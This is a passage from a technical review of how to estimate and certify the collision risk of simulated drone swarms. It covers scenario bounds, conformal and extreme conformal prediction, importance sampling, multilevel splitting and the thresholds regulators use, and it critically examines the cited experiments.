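One avoidance manoeuvre can also trigger another. For example, drone 1 may swerve around drone 2 into the path of drone 3, which then brakes in front of drone 4. A model of drones 3 and 4 with randomly moving neighbours includes such swerves at their average frequency, but doesn't capture that they happen just when drones 1 and 2 are at risk of colliding. The decision trees are also least accurate in crowds. Drones had at least three neighbours within communication range in 68% of the cases where the trees disagreed with the networks.

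Margapuri and colleagues provide weak evidence that a pair of agents behaves differently when other agents are present. They tested six settings of a parameter that strengthens the avoidance between agents, with 100 rollouts for each setting and number of agents. At the three strongest settings, two agents alone violated the safety margin in 3% to 4% of rollouts. Three agents form three pairs, so if each pair behaved as it did alone, violations would occur in at most 9% to 12% of rollouts. The observed rates were 14% to 17%. The samples are small, and each experiment scales its margins differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

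A swarm can fail without any two drones colliding. For example, three drones can deadlock if each waits for the next one to move. To detect this, the engineer has to simulate at least those three together.

### Adding up the agents' risks

The union bound also becomes too conservative when each agent has its own requirement and its own data. In *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) study m agents that choose a shared decision, such as a common flight plan. Each agent tests the decision against its own sampled scenarios. The usual approach computes an upper bound on each agent's risk and adds the m bounds. But all the risks would reach their bounds together only if every agent's sample happened to be misleading in the same way, which is very unlikely.

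The new theory bounds the risks collectively. Write Vᵢ for the probability that the decision fails agent i's requirement. With confidence 1−β,

(1−V₁)(1−V₂)…(1−Vₘ) ≥ t

where t depends on the number of scenarios, the number of support scenarios and β. Under this condition, the sum of the risks is largest when they are all equal, so the probability that any requirement fails is at most m(1 − t^(1/m)). This never exceeds ln(1/t), however many agents there are.

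In the paper's example, each agent has 1,000 scenarios, there are at most 100 support scenarios in total, and β is 10⁻⁵. The bound is 15.8% for one agent. Adding up separate limits gives more than 100% at about 50 agents, while the collective bound levels off at about 17.2%. Another comparison uses ten agents with 1,500 scenarios and four support scenarios each. The separate limits add up to 21.6%, and the collective bound is 5.4%. (The column headings in that comparison appear to be swapped.)

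These gains require the agents' scenarios to be independent of each other and the cap on support scenarios not to grow with the number of agents. The second condition holds for a shared decision of fixed size, but not if each new drone adds its own parameters, such as the radius of its tube.

The first condition makes the theory less useful for a simulated swarm. All twenty drones fly in the same weather during a rollout, so their records are dependent. To meet the condition, the engineer would need 1,000 separate rollouts for each drone, or 20,000 in total, for a bound of about 17%. With the same cap of 100 support scenarios, treating "every drone meets its requirement" as a single criterion would give a bound of 15.8% from 1,000 complete rollouts, and about 0.8% from 20,000. The multi-criteria theory helps most when agents collect data separately and can't share it, for example because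 they belong to different operators.

### From ten drones to a hundred

A box around the positions of a hundred drones at one step has 600 parameters, so the sufficient sample-size formula from scenario optimization gives about 122,800 rollouts at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, compared with 26,764 for twenty drones. *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2020) describes this growth as a major obstacle and identifies a class of problems that avoids it. In these problems, the uncertainty affects only the cost, which depends on the agents' combined decision. The paper's example is a fleet of electric vehicles, whose charging cost depends on total demand. The number of samples then depends on the number of variables in one agent's decision and not on the number of agents. Collisions don't fit this class because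 they depend on the positions of individual pairs of drones, which can't be recovered from a total.

A bound applies only to the swarm size that the engineer simulated, even if a larger swarm would need no extra samples, because rollouts with ten drones and with a hundred have different distributions. This is easy to overlook in the example, where each drone observes only its two nearest neighbours and the same network runs unchanged in a swarm of any size.

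Suppose the drones fly in a line, and each one swerves 5% farther than the drone in front. If the first drone swerves by 10 cm, the tenth swerves by about 16 cm, but in a line of a hundred, the last would swerve by more than 12 m. If each drone instead swerved 5% less than the one in front, the disturbance would fade along the line. An engineer who tests only ten drones could easily miss the difference between these two policies.

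Extending a guarantee to a larger swarm therefore requires an assumption about how the swarm behaves as it grows. A plausible assumption would combine constant density, a limited range of interaction, and a limit below one on how strongly each drone passes on a disturbance. With constant density, the number of pairs that ever come close grows in proportion to the number of drones, so the sum over pairs would grow more slowly. Farooq and Iqbal propose exploiting the independence of distant pairs, or checking nearby groups together and then combining the results, but leave both for later work.

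Tests with 10, 20 and 40 drones can show a trend, but they can't prove that it continues to 100. If the swarm is fixed at 100 drones, simulating all of them avoids any assumption about growth, but requires 30,000 policy evaluations per rollout instead of the 3,000 needed for ten drones. If the swarm's size varies in use, the engineer can include size in the sampling distribution. The resulting guarantee is an average over the sizes, so the risk at the largest size may still be high.

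## What does a coverage figure say about a rare catastrophe?

A tube that covers 99.9% of rollouts leaves out one in a thousand, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad that rollout can be. One drone might drift 10 cm outside the tube, or two might collide and make their neighbours swerve into the next row, until all twenty are on the ground. The coverage figure would be correct even if every catastrophic rollout fell in the missing 0.1%.

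### Severity

The conformal threshold q is chosen by rank, so the size of the worst scores does not affect it. With 9,999 calibration rollouts and α = 0.1%, q is the 9,990th smallest score, and nine rollouts score higher. Those nine could have left the tube by 10 cm or by 10 km, and q would be the same. Similarly, a pass/fail monitor records one fail whether two drones touch or all twenty crash.

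The engineer can bring severity back by counting more than one kind of event. Suppose 10,000 rollouts contain 20 collisions, and each involves only two drones. At 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the chance of any collision is 0.29%. The bound on a collision that spreads to a third drone, which never happened, is 0.03%. Two drones lost in 0.29% of flights is 0.0058 drones per flight, and twenty lost in 0.03% of flights is 0.006. So a cascade that nobody has seen adds as much to the upper limit on losses as the 20 collisions on record. (Using both bounds together lowers the confidence to 90%.)

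More rollouts without a cascade would shrink the second figure, but the engineer needs to examine at least one cascade to learn how one unfolds.

### Dense encounters

Coverage is also an average over all missions in the sampling distribution. Suppose 1% of missions include a dense encounter, such as two halves of the swarm crossing through the same gap, and the swarm fails in 8% of these missions and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.09%, which meets a limit of 0.1% despite the 8% failure rate in missions with dense encounters.

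The overall limit does imply something about the dense encounters, but not much:

P(failure | dense) ≤ P(failure) / P(dense)

If the overall failure rate is at most 0.1% and dense encounters make up 1% of cases, the failure rate in dense encounters can be as high as 10%. If they are rarer, the same overall limit allows an even higher failure rate in them.

An operator would like a separate guarantee for every starting condition, called conditional coverage. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, note that this is generally impossible to guarantee under assumptions as weak as those of conformal prediction. A workable compromise is to define a few groups of missions in advance and calibrate each on its own rollouts, but a group that is rare in the sampling distribution has few rollouts. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees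 for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers want an error margin for each region of the airframe, but data are expensive and some regions have almost none.

In the drone example, 20,000 calibration rollouts would include about 200 dense encounters. At a 95% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 0.15 percentage points when calibrating on all 20,000 rollouts and 1.5 points when calibrating on only the 200. A 99.9% tube for dense encounters is not possible, because 200 rollouts are too few to give a finite threshold at that level. The engineer can deliberately simulate more dense encounters and report them separately. If 2,995 of these run without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence.

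### Exposure

A risk per mission accumulates. If each mission fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n missions is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If the probability of failure per mission is p = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in n = 1,000 independent missions is 63%. A fleet that flies 100 missions a day flies that many in ten days. After 5,000 missions, the chance is over 99%.

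Missions are rarely independent, since many may share a day's weather. If failures cluster, the chance of having none is higher, but the expected number is still one per thousand missions, so the bad days have several failures.

Conformal sets add another kind of dependence, because every later flight relies on the same calibration rollouts. With 999 rollouts and α = 0.1%, q is the largest calibration score. At least one of the next 1,000 flights exceeds q if the largest of all 1,999 scores comes from a new flight, which by exchangeability has probability 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. This is lower than 63% because all the later flights share the same q, which one unusually bad calibration rollout can raise and an unusually mild set can leave too low.

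An operator can also start from a risk target for the fleet's whole service life. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 independent missions at 1%, the risk per mission has to be about one in 100,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 298,000 rollouts without a failure. As a rule of thumb, these targets require roughly 300 rollouts for every mission the fleet will fly.

### The price of direct evidence

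The table applies the 3/N rule for rollouts without a failure, at 95% confidence, to flights of 30 seconds.

| Upper limit on the failure probability | Rollouts without a failure | Simulating one flight per second | Flying them for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 25 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days | 2.8 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years | 2,800 years |

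Real test flights stop being practical somewhere in the second row. Simulation goes further, and a thousand processors at one flight per second each would finish the third row in five weeks. But a simulator's own errors can easily be larger than one in a billion. (Methods that steer the simulation towards failures can also reduce these numbers.)

Raising the confidence level increases the number of rollouts needed comparatively little. For a limit of one in a million, 99.9999% confidence takes 13.8 million clean rollouts, less than five times as many as 95% confidence.

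A conformal threshold q is infinite if α is below 1/(m+1), because a new rollout's score exceeds all m calibration scores with probability 1/(m+1), and the data don't limit by how much. The reachable set then contains every conceivable flight, including collisions. For α of one in a million, a finite threshold requires at least 999,999 calibration rollouts. With exactly that many, q is the largest calibration score, and there is a 37% chance that the true probability of a new score exceeding q is more than one in a million.

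### Extrapolating the tail

Regulators of flood defences and banks often ask for confidence levels so high that standard conformal prediction gives an infinite threshold with the available data. Pasche and colleagues designed extreme conformal prediction for such cases. It extrapolates from the largest observed scores to get a finite threshold.

The engineer first picks a high threshold u, for example the score that 5% of the calibration rollouts exceed. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values, shows that for most common distributions the scores beyond a high enough u follow approximately one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

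P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(y−u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess over u, and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the scores have a finite maximum. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off more slowly, so very large scores are more common. After fitting σ and ξ to the scores above u, the engineer can solve the formula for the score that only one rollout in 100,000 exceeds, even with far fewer than 100,000 rollouts.

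The fitted value may be too low, so Pasche and colleagues don't use it directly. They split α in half and compute a confidence interval that contains the 1−α/2 quantile of the scores with probability at least 1−α/2. They then use the upper end of that interval as the new threshold. They prove that the resulting conformal set has coverage of at least 1−α, provided the interval is correct.

For the twenty drones, the threshold depends strongly on the shape parameter ξ. Suppose 49 of 999 calibration rollouts have errors above 1.3 m, and σ is 0.2 m. For a risk of one in 100,000, the threshold is 2.1 m if ξ is −0.2, 3.0 m if ξ is 0, and 5.8 m if ξ is 0.2. With about 50 scores to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, which is barely small enough to tell these three values apart. The interval has to allow for all of them, so the sets from this method are often wide.

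Pasche and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with between 1,000 and 10,000 calibration points and permitted risks from one in 1,000 down to one in 100,000. In most of these settings, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals. The plain fitted quantile often gave too little coverage, particularly with small samples. The most cautious interval, based on the profile likelihood, reached the required average coverage in every setting when the predictions were perfect, and fell slightly short in one setting when they came from a neural network. However, with 1,000 points and the smallest risk, its calculation ran into numerical difficulties in 85% of repetitions.

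They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At 99.99% confidence, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals, while the new method's intervals were finite and met the coverage target for every forecasting model. This is weak evidence of coverage at that level, since the target allows an average of only 1.4 exceedances in 38 years. If days were independent, a method with twice the permitted risk would still pass almost a quarter of the time. The test also ends in 1999, because a major shift in the river's behaviour made later data unsuitable.

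Getting a finite threshold requires assuming that the scores beyond the data continue the pattern of the largest scores within it, an assumption ordinary conformal prediction doesn't need. The artificial data had Student-t or Gaussian noise, whose tails are smooth, so they could not show what happens when the pattern breaks, as it may well do in a swarm. Suppose that in one flight in 100,000 the positioning signal fails and the whole formation scatters. The chance that 10,000 rollouts contain no such flight is 90%. The 500 largest scores would then all come from ordinary gusts, the curve would fit them well, and the extrapolated limit for one flight in a million would account only for gusts, not for signal failures.

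Near misses are a better case for extrapolation. If drones collide for the same reasons that they come within 0.7 m, the distribution of the smallest separation probably has no break at 0.5 m. The engineer can partly check this by replaying the closest approaches and looking for a common cause. A cascade is harder to extrapolate because it starts only after the first collision, so collision-free flights provide no data on it.

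### Small probability, large distance

Liu and colleagues worked out when a tube with high coverage also stays close to every reachable state, which high coverage alone does not guarantee. Their analysis covers closed loops without outside disturbances, so it would apply to the twenty drones only in still air. It also requires three conditions.

Every starting state must lie in a ball of some fixed radius that fits inside the starting set, which rules out thin spikes and sharp corners. Nearby flights must not separate faster than a rate L, so that after time T they are at most e^(LT) times as far apart as at the start. The sampling density must be at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set. Together, these conditions guarantee a minimum probability for a neighbourhood of a given size around any reachable state. A tube whose violation probability is below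 that minimum cannot miss any such neighbourhood entirely.

The example swarm would probably violate the condition on separation. Each drone observes its two nearest neighbours, so its observation jumps when the third nearest drone becomes the second nearest. The network's action can jump too, so two almost identical flights may suddenly diverge.

Liu and colleagues illustrated the sampling condition by drawing starting points from a disk in three ways. With a million samples drawn evenly, one estimator's error was 0.007. When the density fell towards the edge of the disk, the error was 0.06 or 0.18, depending on how fast it fell, although the reachable set was the same each time. Weather records are similarly sparse at the extremes, since the strongest gusts are the rarest.

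Even if all the conditions hold, the worst-case number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables n. To get an actual figure, let r be the accuracy required, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and δ the permitted chance of failing to reach that accuracy. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any method based on independent samples, some system in this class requires at least

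N = (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

For the drones' 120 variables, a ratio e^(LT)·R/r of 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 10⁸⁴ samples.

The proof uses two sets that are hard to tell apart. Each is a large ball with a small round hole, and the holes are in different places. A sample shows which set is the real one only if it lands where one of them has its hole. With a ratio of 10, the hole's radius is about a fifth of the ball's, so in 120 dimensions the hole has only 0.2¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁴, of the ball's volume.

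If the colliding states lie where the hole may be, no feasible number of samples could show whether the swarm can collide. An engineer who only wants to bound the collision probability can ignore this limit, because such a collision has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁴ under this sampling distribution. The limit matters if the distribution is wrong or if an opponent can deliberately steer the swarm into that region.

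The 10⁸⁴ figure is a worst case for recovering the whole set, whereas the number of rollouts needed to bound one score doesn't depend on the number of variables. Liu and colleagues also note that a particular system may need far fewer samples than the worst one, depending on how likely its least likely neighbourhood is. Dimension still had a clear effect in their simulated robot arms. By their fitted error rates, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with two links (four state variables) and about 65 times as many for one with four links (eight variables).

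### What authorities ask for

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States require a catastrophic failure of an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which by convention means about one in a billion per flight hour. For a 30-second flight, that is one in 120 billion. Direct evidence at 95% confidence would take about 360 billion rollouts without a failure. Three million clean rollouts support a limit of about 0.00012 per flight hour, which is 120,000 times the airliner figure. (The convention is for aircraft that carry passengers, and nobody applies it to small drones as a matter of course. It is still the best-known number for "safe enough" in the air.)

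Manufacturers argue from the design instead of flying three billion hours to prove the point, and the rules also require that no single failure can be catastrophic. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, and about 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to test each part. This argument is hard to apply to the example swarm because its twenty drones are not independent backups for each other. They all run the same network, so if one drone handles a situation wrongly, its neighbours may well do the same.

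The rules for autonomous weapons rely much less on numbers. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic testing. These measures must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, that it stays within the intended time and area, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

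Neither the directive's policy nor its list of responsibilities names a failure probability, a confidence level or a number of tests. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and leaves the values open. Senior officials supply the judgement instead. With some exceptions, three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. An engineer could therefore offer them a failure limit of 1% or of one in a million, and nothing in these provisions would settle which is sufficient. (The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so twenty camera drones would be outside it.)

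The phrase "sufficient confidence" replaced "ensure" in 2023. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023). It is softer, but it is also closer to what testing can establish, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon never fails.

The demand about adaptive opponents is harder to meet with a coverage figure. Rollouts measure how often the swarm fails under randomly chosen conditions. If 0.1% of those conditions lead to a collision, an opponent who finds them can create them every time, so the failure rate in combat could be as high as 100%.

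This wording may be out of date. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg story that Formosa Deportiva ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That deadline passed in early September.

### The case for coverage claims

Coverage figures are still useful for safety, and most of the alternatives are worse. A statement like "We tested the swarm extensively" is too vague to be proved false, but other people can test a claim that at most 0.1% of flights leave the tube. If the true rate is 0.5%, an inspector who runs 3,000 fresh rollouts will see about 15 violations, where the claim allows at most three on average.

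Coverage claims also let readers compare policies, which adjectives like "robust" don't. If two policies each run for 10,000 rollouts under the same sampling distribution, and one has 30 collisions and the other 10, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

An engineer who asks for 99.9% coverage from 200 rollouts gets an infinite set. This is inconvenient but correct, because 200 rollouts are too few to guarantee that coverage with a finite set unless the engineer assumes more. The extrapolated threshold is finite but rests on an extra assumption, which anyone who reports the threshold should state next to it.

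"The swarm is 99.97% safe" is almost meaningless unless the unsafe event is defined. A usable version would be "With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of 30-second flights include two drones closer than 0.5 m at any time step, for starting positions and gusts drawn from a named distribution, based on 10,000 simulated flights without such an event." This version clearly leaves out cascades, dense encounters and a year of operation, so a reader can ask for a separate figure for each.

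If some rollouts fell outside the set, the engineer should publish them too. Nine 30-second recordings take less than five minutes to watch, and they are the only direct evidence of how bad flights outside the set can be.

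## Can rare failures be measured with fewer simulations?

Bounding the collision probability at one in a million takes about three million collision-free rollouts. Measuring a rate that small with a 10% error takes about 100 million plain simulations, nearly all of them uneventful, by the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). Two methods concentrate the simulations on dangerous flights. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this afterwards, while multilevel splitting restarts flights that have already come close to a collision. Both can estimate a tiny probability from a few thousand rollouts, but proving an upper limit on it is much harder.

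### Importance sampling

Write θ for everything random in a rollout, such as starting positions and gusts. The engineer draws θ from a proposal μₚ instead of the sampling distribution μₙ, and gives each rollout a weight, the likelihood ratio w(θ) = μₙ(θ)/μₚ(θ). With ℓ(θ) = 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N rollouts is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(θᵢ) ℓ(θᵢ)

On average this equals the true collision probability, provided that the proposal can produce every condition that leads to a collision.

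Suppose that strong gusts occur in one flight in 1,000, and that the twenty drones collide in 1% of those flights and never in ordinary weather. The collision probability is then one in 100,000. An engineer who simulates strong gusts in half of 10,000 rollouts will see about 50 collisions. Each collision is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is also one in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 14%. Plain simulation would need about five million rollouts to produce 50 collisions.

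The saving is this large because the proposal changes only one quantity. Suppose instead that each drone receives its own normally distributed push at every step, and the proposal shifts all 6,000 pushes by a tenth of a standard deviation. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 7.7, so weights one standard deviation apart differ by a factor of about 2,300, and a handful of rollouts can dominate the estimate. With one shared push per step, the factor is below six. Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) say in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* that people avoid importance sampling in high dimensions because these weights are unreliable. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) points out that a badly chosen proposal can do much worse than plain simulation.

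### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs no weights. For the drones, the engineer chooses six shrinking distances that end at 0.5 m, then proceeds as follows:

1. Start 1,000 rollouts and stop each one when its closest pair first comes within the first distance, or when the flight ends.
2. Save the complete joint state of every rollout that reached the distance, including the wind and the time.
3. Copy these saved states until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy with new random gusts towards the next distance.
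4. Repeat up to the last distance, then multiply the six success rates.

If a tenth of the rollouts succeed at each level, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give an approximate formula for the squared relative error with M rollouts per level:

Σₖ (1−pₖ)/(pₖM) = 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054

The relative error is the square root of this, about 23%. Plain simulation has a squared relative error of (1−p)/(pN), so it needs about 18.5 million full rollouts to match the accuracy of 6,000 partial ones. The 23% figure assumes that the levels are independent. They aren't, because copies of the same near miss share their earlier trajectory, so the error is usually larger in practice.

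The copies must also be able to diverge. If the policy and the physics are deterministic and the simulator fixes all the gusts before take-off, ten copies of a near miss will all fly the same path. López and Azarbahram therefore require a simulator that can restart from a saved state and draw fresh randomness from there on. Drawing gusts and sensor noise at each step provides this randomness. Adding noise only to separate the copies changes the system, so the estimate would apply to a noisier swarm than the one the engineer wanted to test.

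If only the starting state is random, the engineer can use subset simulation. This method makes small random changes to the starting states that led to near misses and keeps the new states that still reach the level. An acceptance rule preserves the original distribution, but the samples depend on one another.

### Measuring progress towards a failure

Splitting works well only if the levels measure how close a flight is to failing. Two drones flying side by side 0.8 m apart may be safe, while two that are 5 m apart and closing at 10 m/s are half a second from impact. If the engineer ranks flights by separation alone, the method copies the first pair instead of the second.

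*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) measures how close each trajectory comes to violating a temporal-logic formula. At each stage it lowers a threshold on this distance, discards the trajectories that stay above it, and refills the sample from those below.

In statistical model checking, software can derive the levels from the model by searching backwards from the failure and counting the steps to it. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) add timing to this count. Suppose a system fails only if its backup power supply breaks down before the mains does. Two states in which both are working can then be at very different distances from failure, depending on when each supply is due to break down. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026)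 also redraw the remaining times during a run and stop runs that can no longer fail before the deadline. They report substantially more accurate estimates for fault trees and a queueing network.

The second idea applies directly to drones. If the closest pair is 20 m apart with one second left, and no pair can close faster than 15 m/s, the rollout can end there and count as safe. The backwards search is harder to apply because it needs an explicit list of the system's transitions, which a simulator running a neural policy doesn't provide.

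Zaker and colleagues tested splitting on two simulated self-driving cars that change into the same middle lane. One car notices the other when the zones around the two cars overlap, and turns back if a collision is near. The levels are six nested ellipses around each car. For each zone size, they averaged 100 estimates, each from 100 simulated trajectories per level.

| Zone size, relative to the car | Splitting, collisions per million | Plain simulation, collisions per million |
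|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 191 | 180 |
| 1.63 | 86 | 79 |
| 1.67 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1.74 | 0.54 | 0 |

Zaker and colleagues take the three zeros as evidence that splitting is superior. Splitting and plain simulation agree well in the first two rows, but the third is odd. Plain simulation's rates of exactly 180 and 79 per million suggest a million runs per row. If the splitting estimate in the third row is right, a million plain runs should produce seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.05%. Either plain simulation had fewer runs in that row or splitting overestimated the risk. The cars also used a simple steering rule, so the experiment did not test neural policies.

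### Searching for a likely crash

Adaptive stress testing searches for crashes without estimating how often they occur. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in the 2010s to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise and the pilots' manoeuvres. Its reward rises when it causes a near collision and falls when it uses unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find plausible failures.

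A crash found this way proves that the swarm can crash, and engineers can replay it to find out why. But it doesn't establish how probable crashes are, since it might be one of a few possible crashes or one of billions. A search that finds no crash doesn't give an upper bound on that probability either. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. The crashes that searches find are still useful for designing a proposal distribution, since they show where some of the dangerous conditions are.

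### The accident nobody sampled

Suppose the twenty drones can also collide in ordinary weather, in one flight in 50,000, when two of them switch to new nearest neighbours at a bad moment. The true collision probability is then about three in 100,000. The engineer's 10,000 rollouts include 5,000 in ordinary weather, and there is a 90% chance that none of these has a collision. In that case the estimate is still about one in 100,000, a third of the true value, and the error bar is still 14% because it reflects only the variation among the results the engineer saw.

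In the other 10% of cases, a collision in ordinary weather does appear. Its weight is almost 2, so it adds 0.0002 to the estimate and raises it to about seven times the true value. The method is right on average only because rare large overestimates balance frequent underestimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

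A swarm can fail in many ways. The drones might collide in a doorway, in a chain of swerves or when two halves of the formation cross. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe how an automatic search can overlook some kinds of failure. Some methods repeatedly move a single proposal towards the most promising sample so far, so it can settle on one kind and neglect the others.

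Splitting can miss an accident too. If a chain of swerves begins in one flight in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 rollouts contain none, and copies of doorway near misses may never produce one. Repeating the whole procedure ten times raises the chance of at least one such chain among the initial rollouts to 63%. A run with a much higher estimate than the rest is therefore a warning, and the engineer shouldn't discard it as an outlier.

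These estimates can more easily show that a policy is dangerous than that it is safe. An estimate that is never negative and right on average has at most a 5% chance of exceeding twenty times the true value, so with 95% confidence the collision probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. No similar argument gives an upper limit on the collision probability.

### What a certified upper bound costs

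Helal and Elvira address this by sampling from several proposals at once and weighting each sample by the whole mixture. This wastes rollouts when most of the proposals are irrelevant. If one pair of drones causes nearly all the risk, but the engineer divides the rollouts equally among proposals for all 190 pairs, a 500-fold reduction in rollouts shrinks to less than threefold. The mixture also covers only the kinds of failure that a person or a search has included.

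Defensive sampling guards against the others by drawing part of the sample from ordinary conditions:

μₚ = α μₛ + (1−α) μₙ

Here μₛ concentrates on the region that looks dangerous. No weight can exceed W = 1/(1−α), because the proposal draws every condition at least 1−α times as often as the sampling distribution does. Dietrich and colleagues use this limit to derive a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1−β,

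p ≤ p̂ + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

where V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted results. This is the empirical Bernstein bound that Margapuri and colleagues applied to swarm rollouts, with the last term multiplied by W.

They use the guarantee to check sets of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe. They first simulate some starting states and train a statistical model to predict where failures occur. They then draw new samples, some from the predicted failure region and some from the whole set.

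In the first test, one car brakes behind another. The simplified model allowed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated cars managed only 3 m/s², so 0.845% of the starting states led to a collision, most of them near the edge of the set. The gap between the bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the usual binomial bound shrank only as 1/√N. The fast rate can't continue indefinitely, because the ordinary samples in the mixture keep the variance above zero.

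The second test was a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a conventional controller, which had to stay between two heights. With a million samples, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound 1.43%, for a true failure rate of about 1.37%. Dietrich and colleagues don't say how many simulations this saves, but their formula limits it. Even with a perfect dangerous region, the bound would be about 0.02 percentage points above the estimate. Plain simulation would need about seven million samples for the same margin, so the saving is at most about sevenfold, before counting the simulations used to find the region. (The reported 1.38% is slightly better than this best case, which rounding and luck could explain.)

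Failures in both tests were fairly common, at around 1%. For very rare failures, this guarantee is weaker than one from plain simulation. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/N, while N plain rollouts without a failure give a bound of 3/N. In the example with strong gusts, the estimate is 0.001%, but the certified bound is 0.17%. If the engineer had used the 10,000 rollouts for plain simulation and seen no collision, the bound would have been 0.03%.

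The certified bound is much higher than the estimate because it must include collisions that 5,000 ordinary rollouts would probably miss. To lower it substantially, the engineer needs many more ordinary rollouts or a proof that no collision can happen in ordinary weather. With such a proof, only the 5,000 rollouts in strong gusts matter. If 50 of them end in collision, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 1.3% for strong gusts and therefore 0.0013% overall. ScenicProver also combines proof and simulation in this way.

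### Simulating known rare conditions separately

Some rare causes are known in advance, such as the loss of satellite positioning over a whole region. In *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) simulate such cases separately because splitting would seldom produce them. They run one set of simulations with the system working and another with it failing, then weight the two results by how often each condition occurs.

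Suppose the drones lose positioning in one flight in 100,000. The engineer forces this failure in 1,000 rollouts, and 300 of them end in a collision. The loss of positioning then contributes 0.3/100,000, or three in a million, to the collision probability. Plain simulation would need about 100 million rollouts to include 1,000 such flights.

Each condition that can be on or off doubles the number of cases, so ten conditions make 1,024. The engineer also has to know how often each one occurs. An error in that frequency carries over directly to the result, which also omits the effect of any condition missing from the list.

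### Tests with many aircraft

Stroeve and colleagues applied splitting to air taxis flying between two suburbs south of Paris. They simulated 5,000 twelve-hour periods with 72 flights each, and used three successively smaller miss distances as the stages before a collision. The probability fell from about one in 100 flights at the first distance to one in 10,000 for a collision.

This was a much easier problem than a swarm. The reported figures imply flights of about 18 minutes with one departure every ten minutes, so on average about two taxis were in the air at once. At one collision per 10,000 flights, plain simulation of the same 360,000 flights would also have found about 36 collisions. The simulated pilots followed advice from a rule-based system, not a neural policy.

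*Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) describes denser traffic from a European project on aircraft that keep themselves apart. The project applied splitting to encounters of eight aircraft and to random traffic. The eight-aircraft case used thirteen levels, set by distances between aircraft that shrank from 6 nautical miles to about 100 m. Earlier levels were based on predicted conflicts, but the new aircraft planned so well that hardly any predicted conflicts remained, so the engineers switched to actual distances. Saving the state of hundreds of aircraft in every copy would have exceeded the computers' memory, so they simulated a box of airspace in which an aircraft leaving on one side re-enters on the other. The project's collision risks were point estimates without a certified upper bound.

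The project also shows that the remedies are hard to combine for larger groups of aircraft. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) dealt with rare equipment failures by grouping the system's many modes and applying importance sampling to the switches between groups. Four years later, Blom and Bakker could use this approach for encounters between two aircraft, but still had no effective version for encounters among several aircraft.

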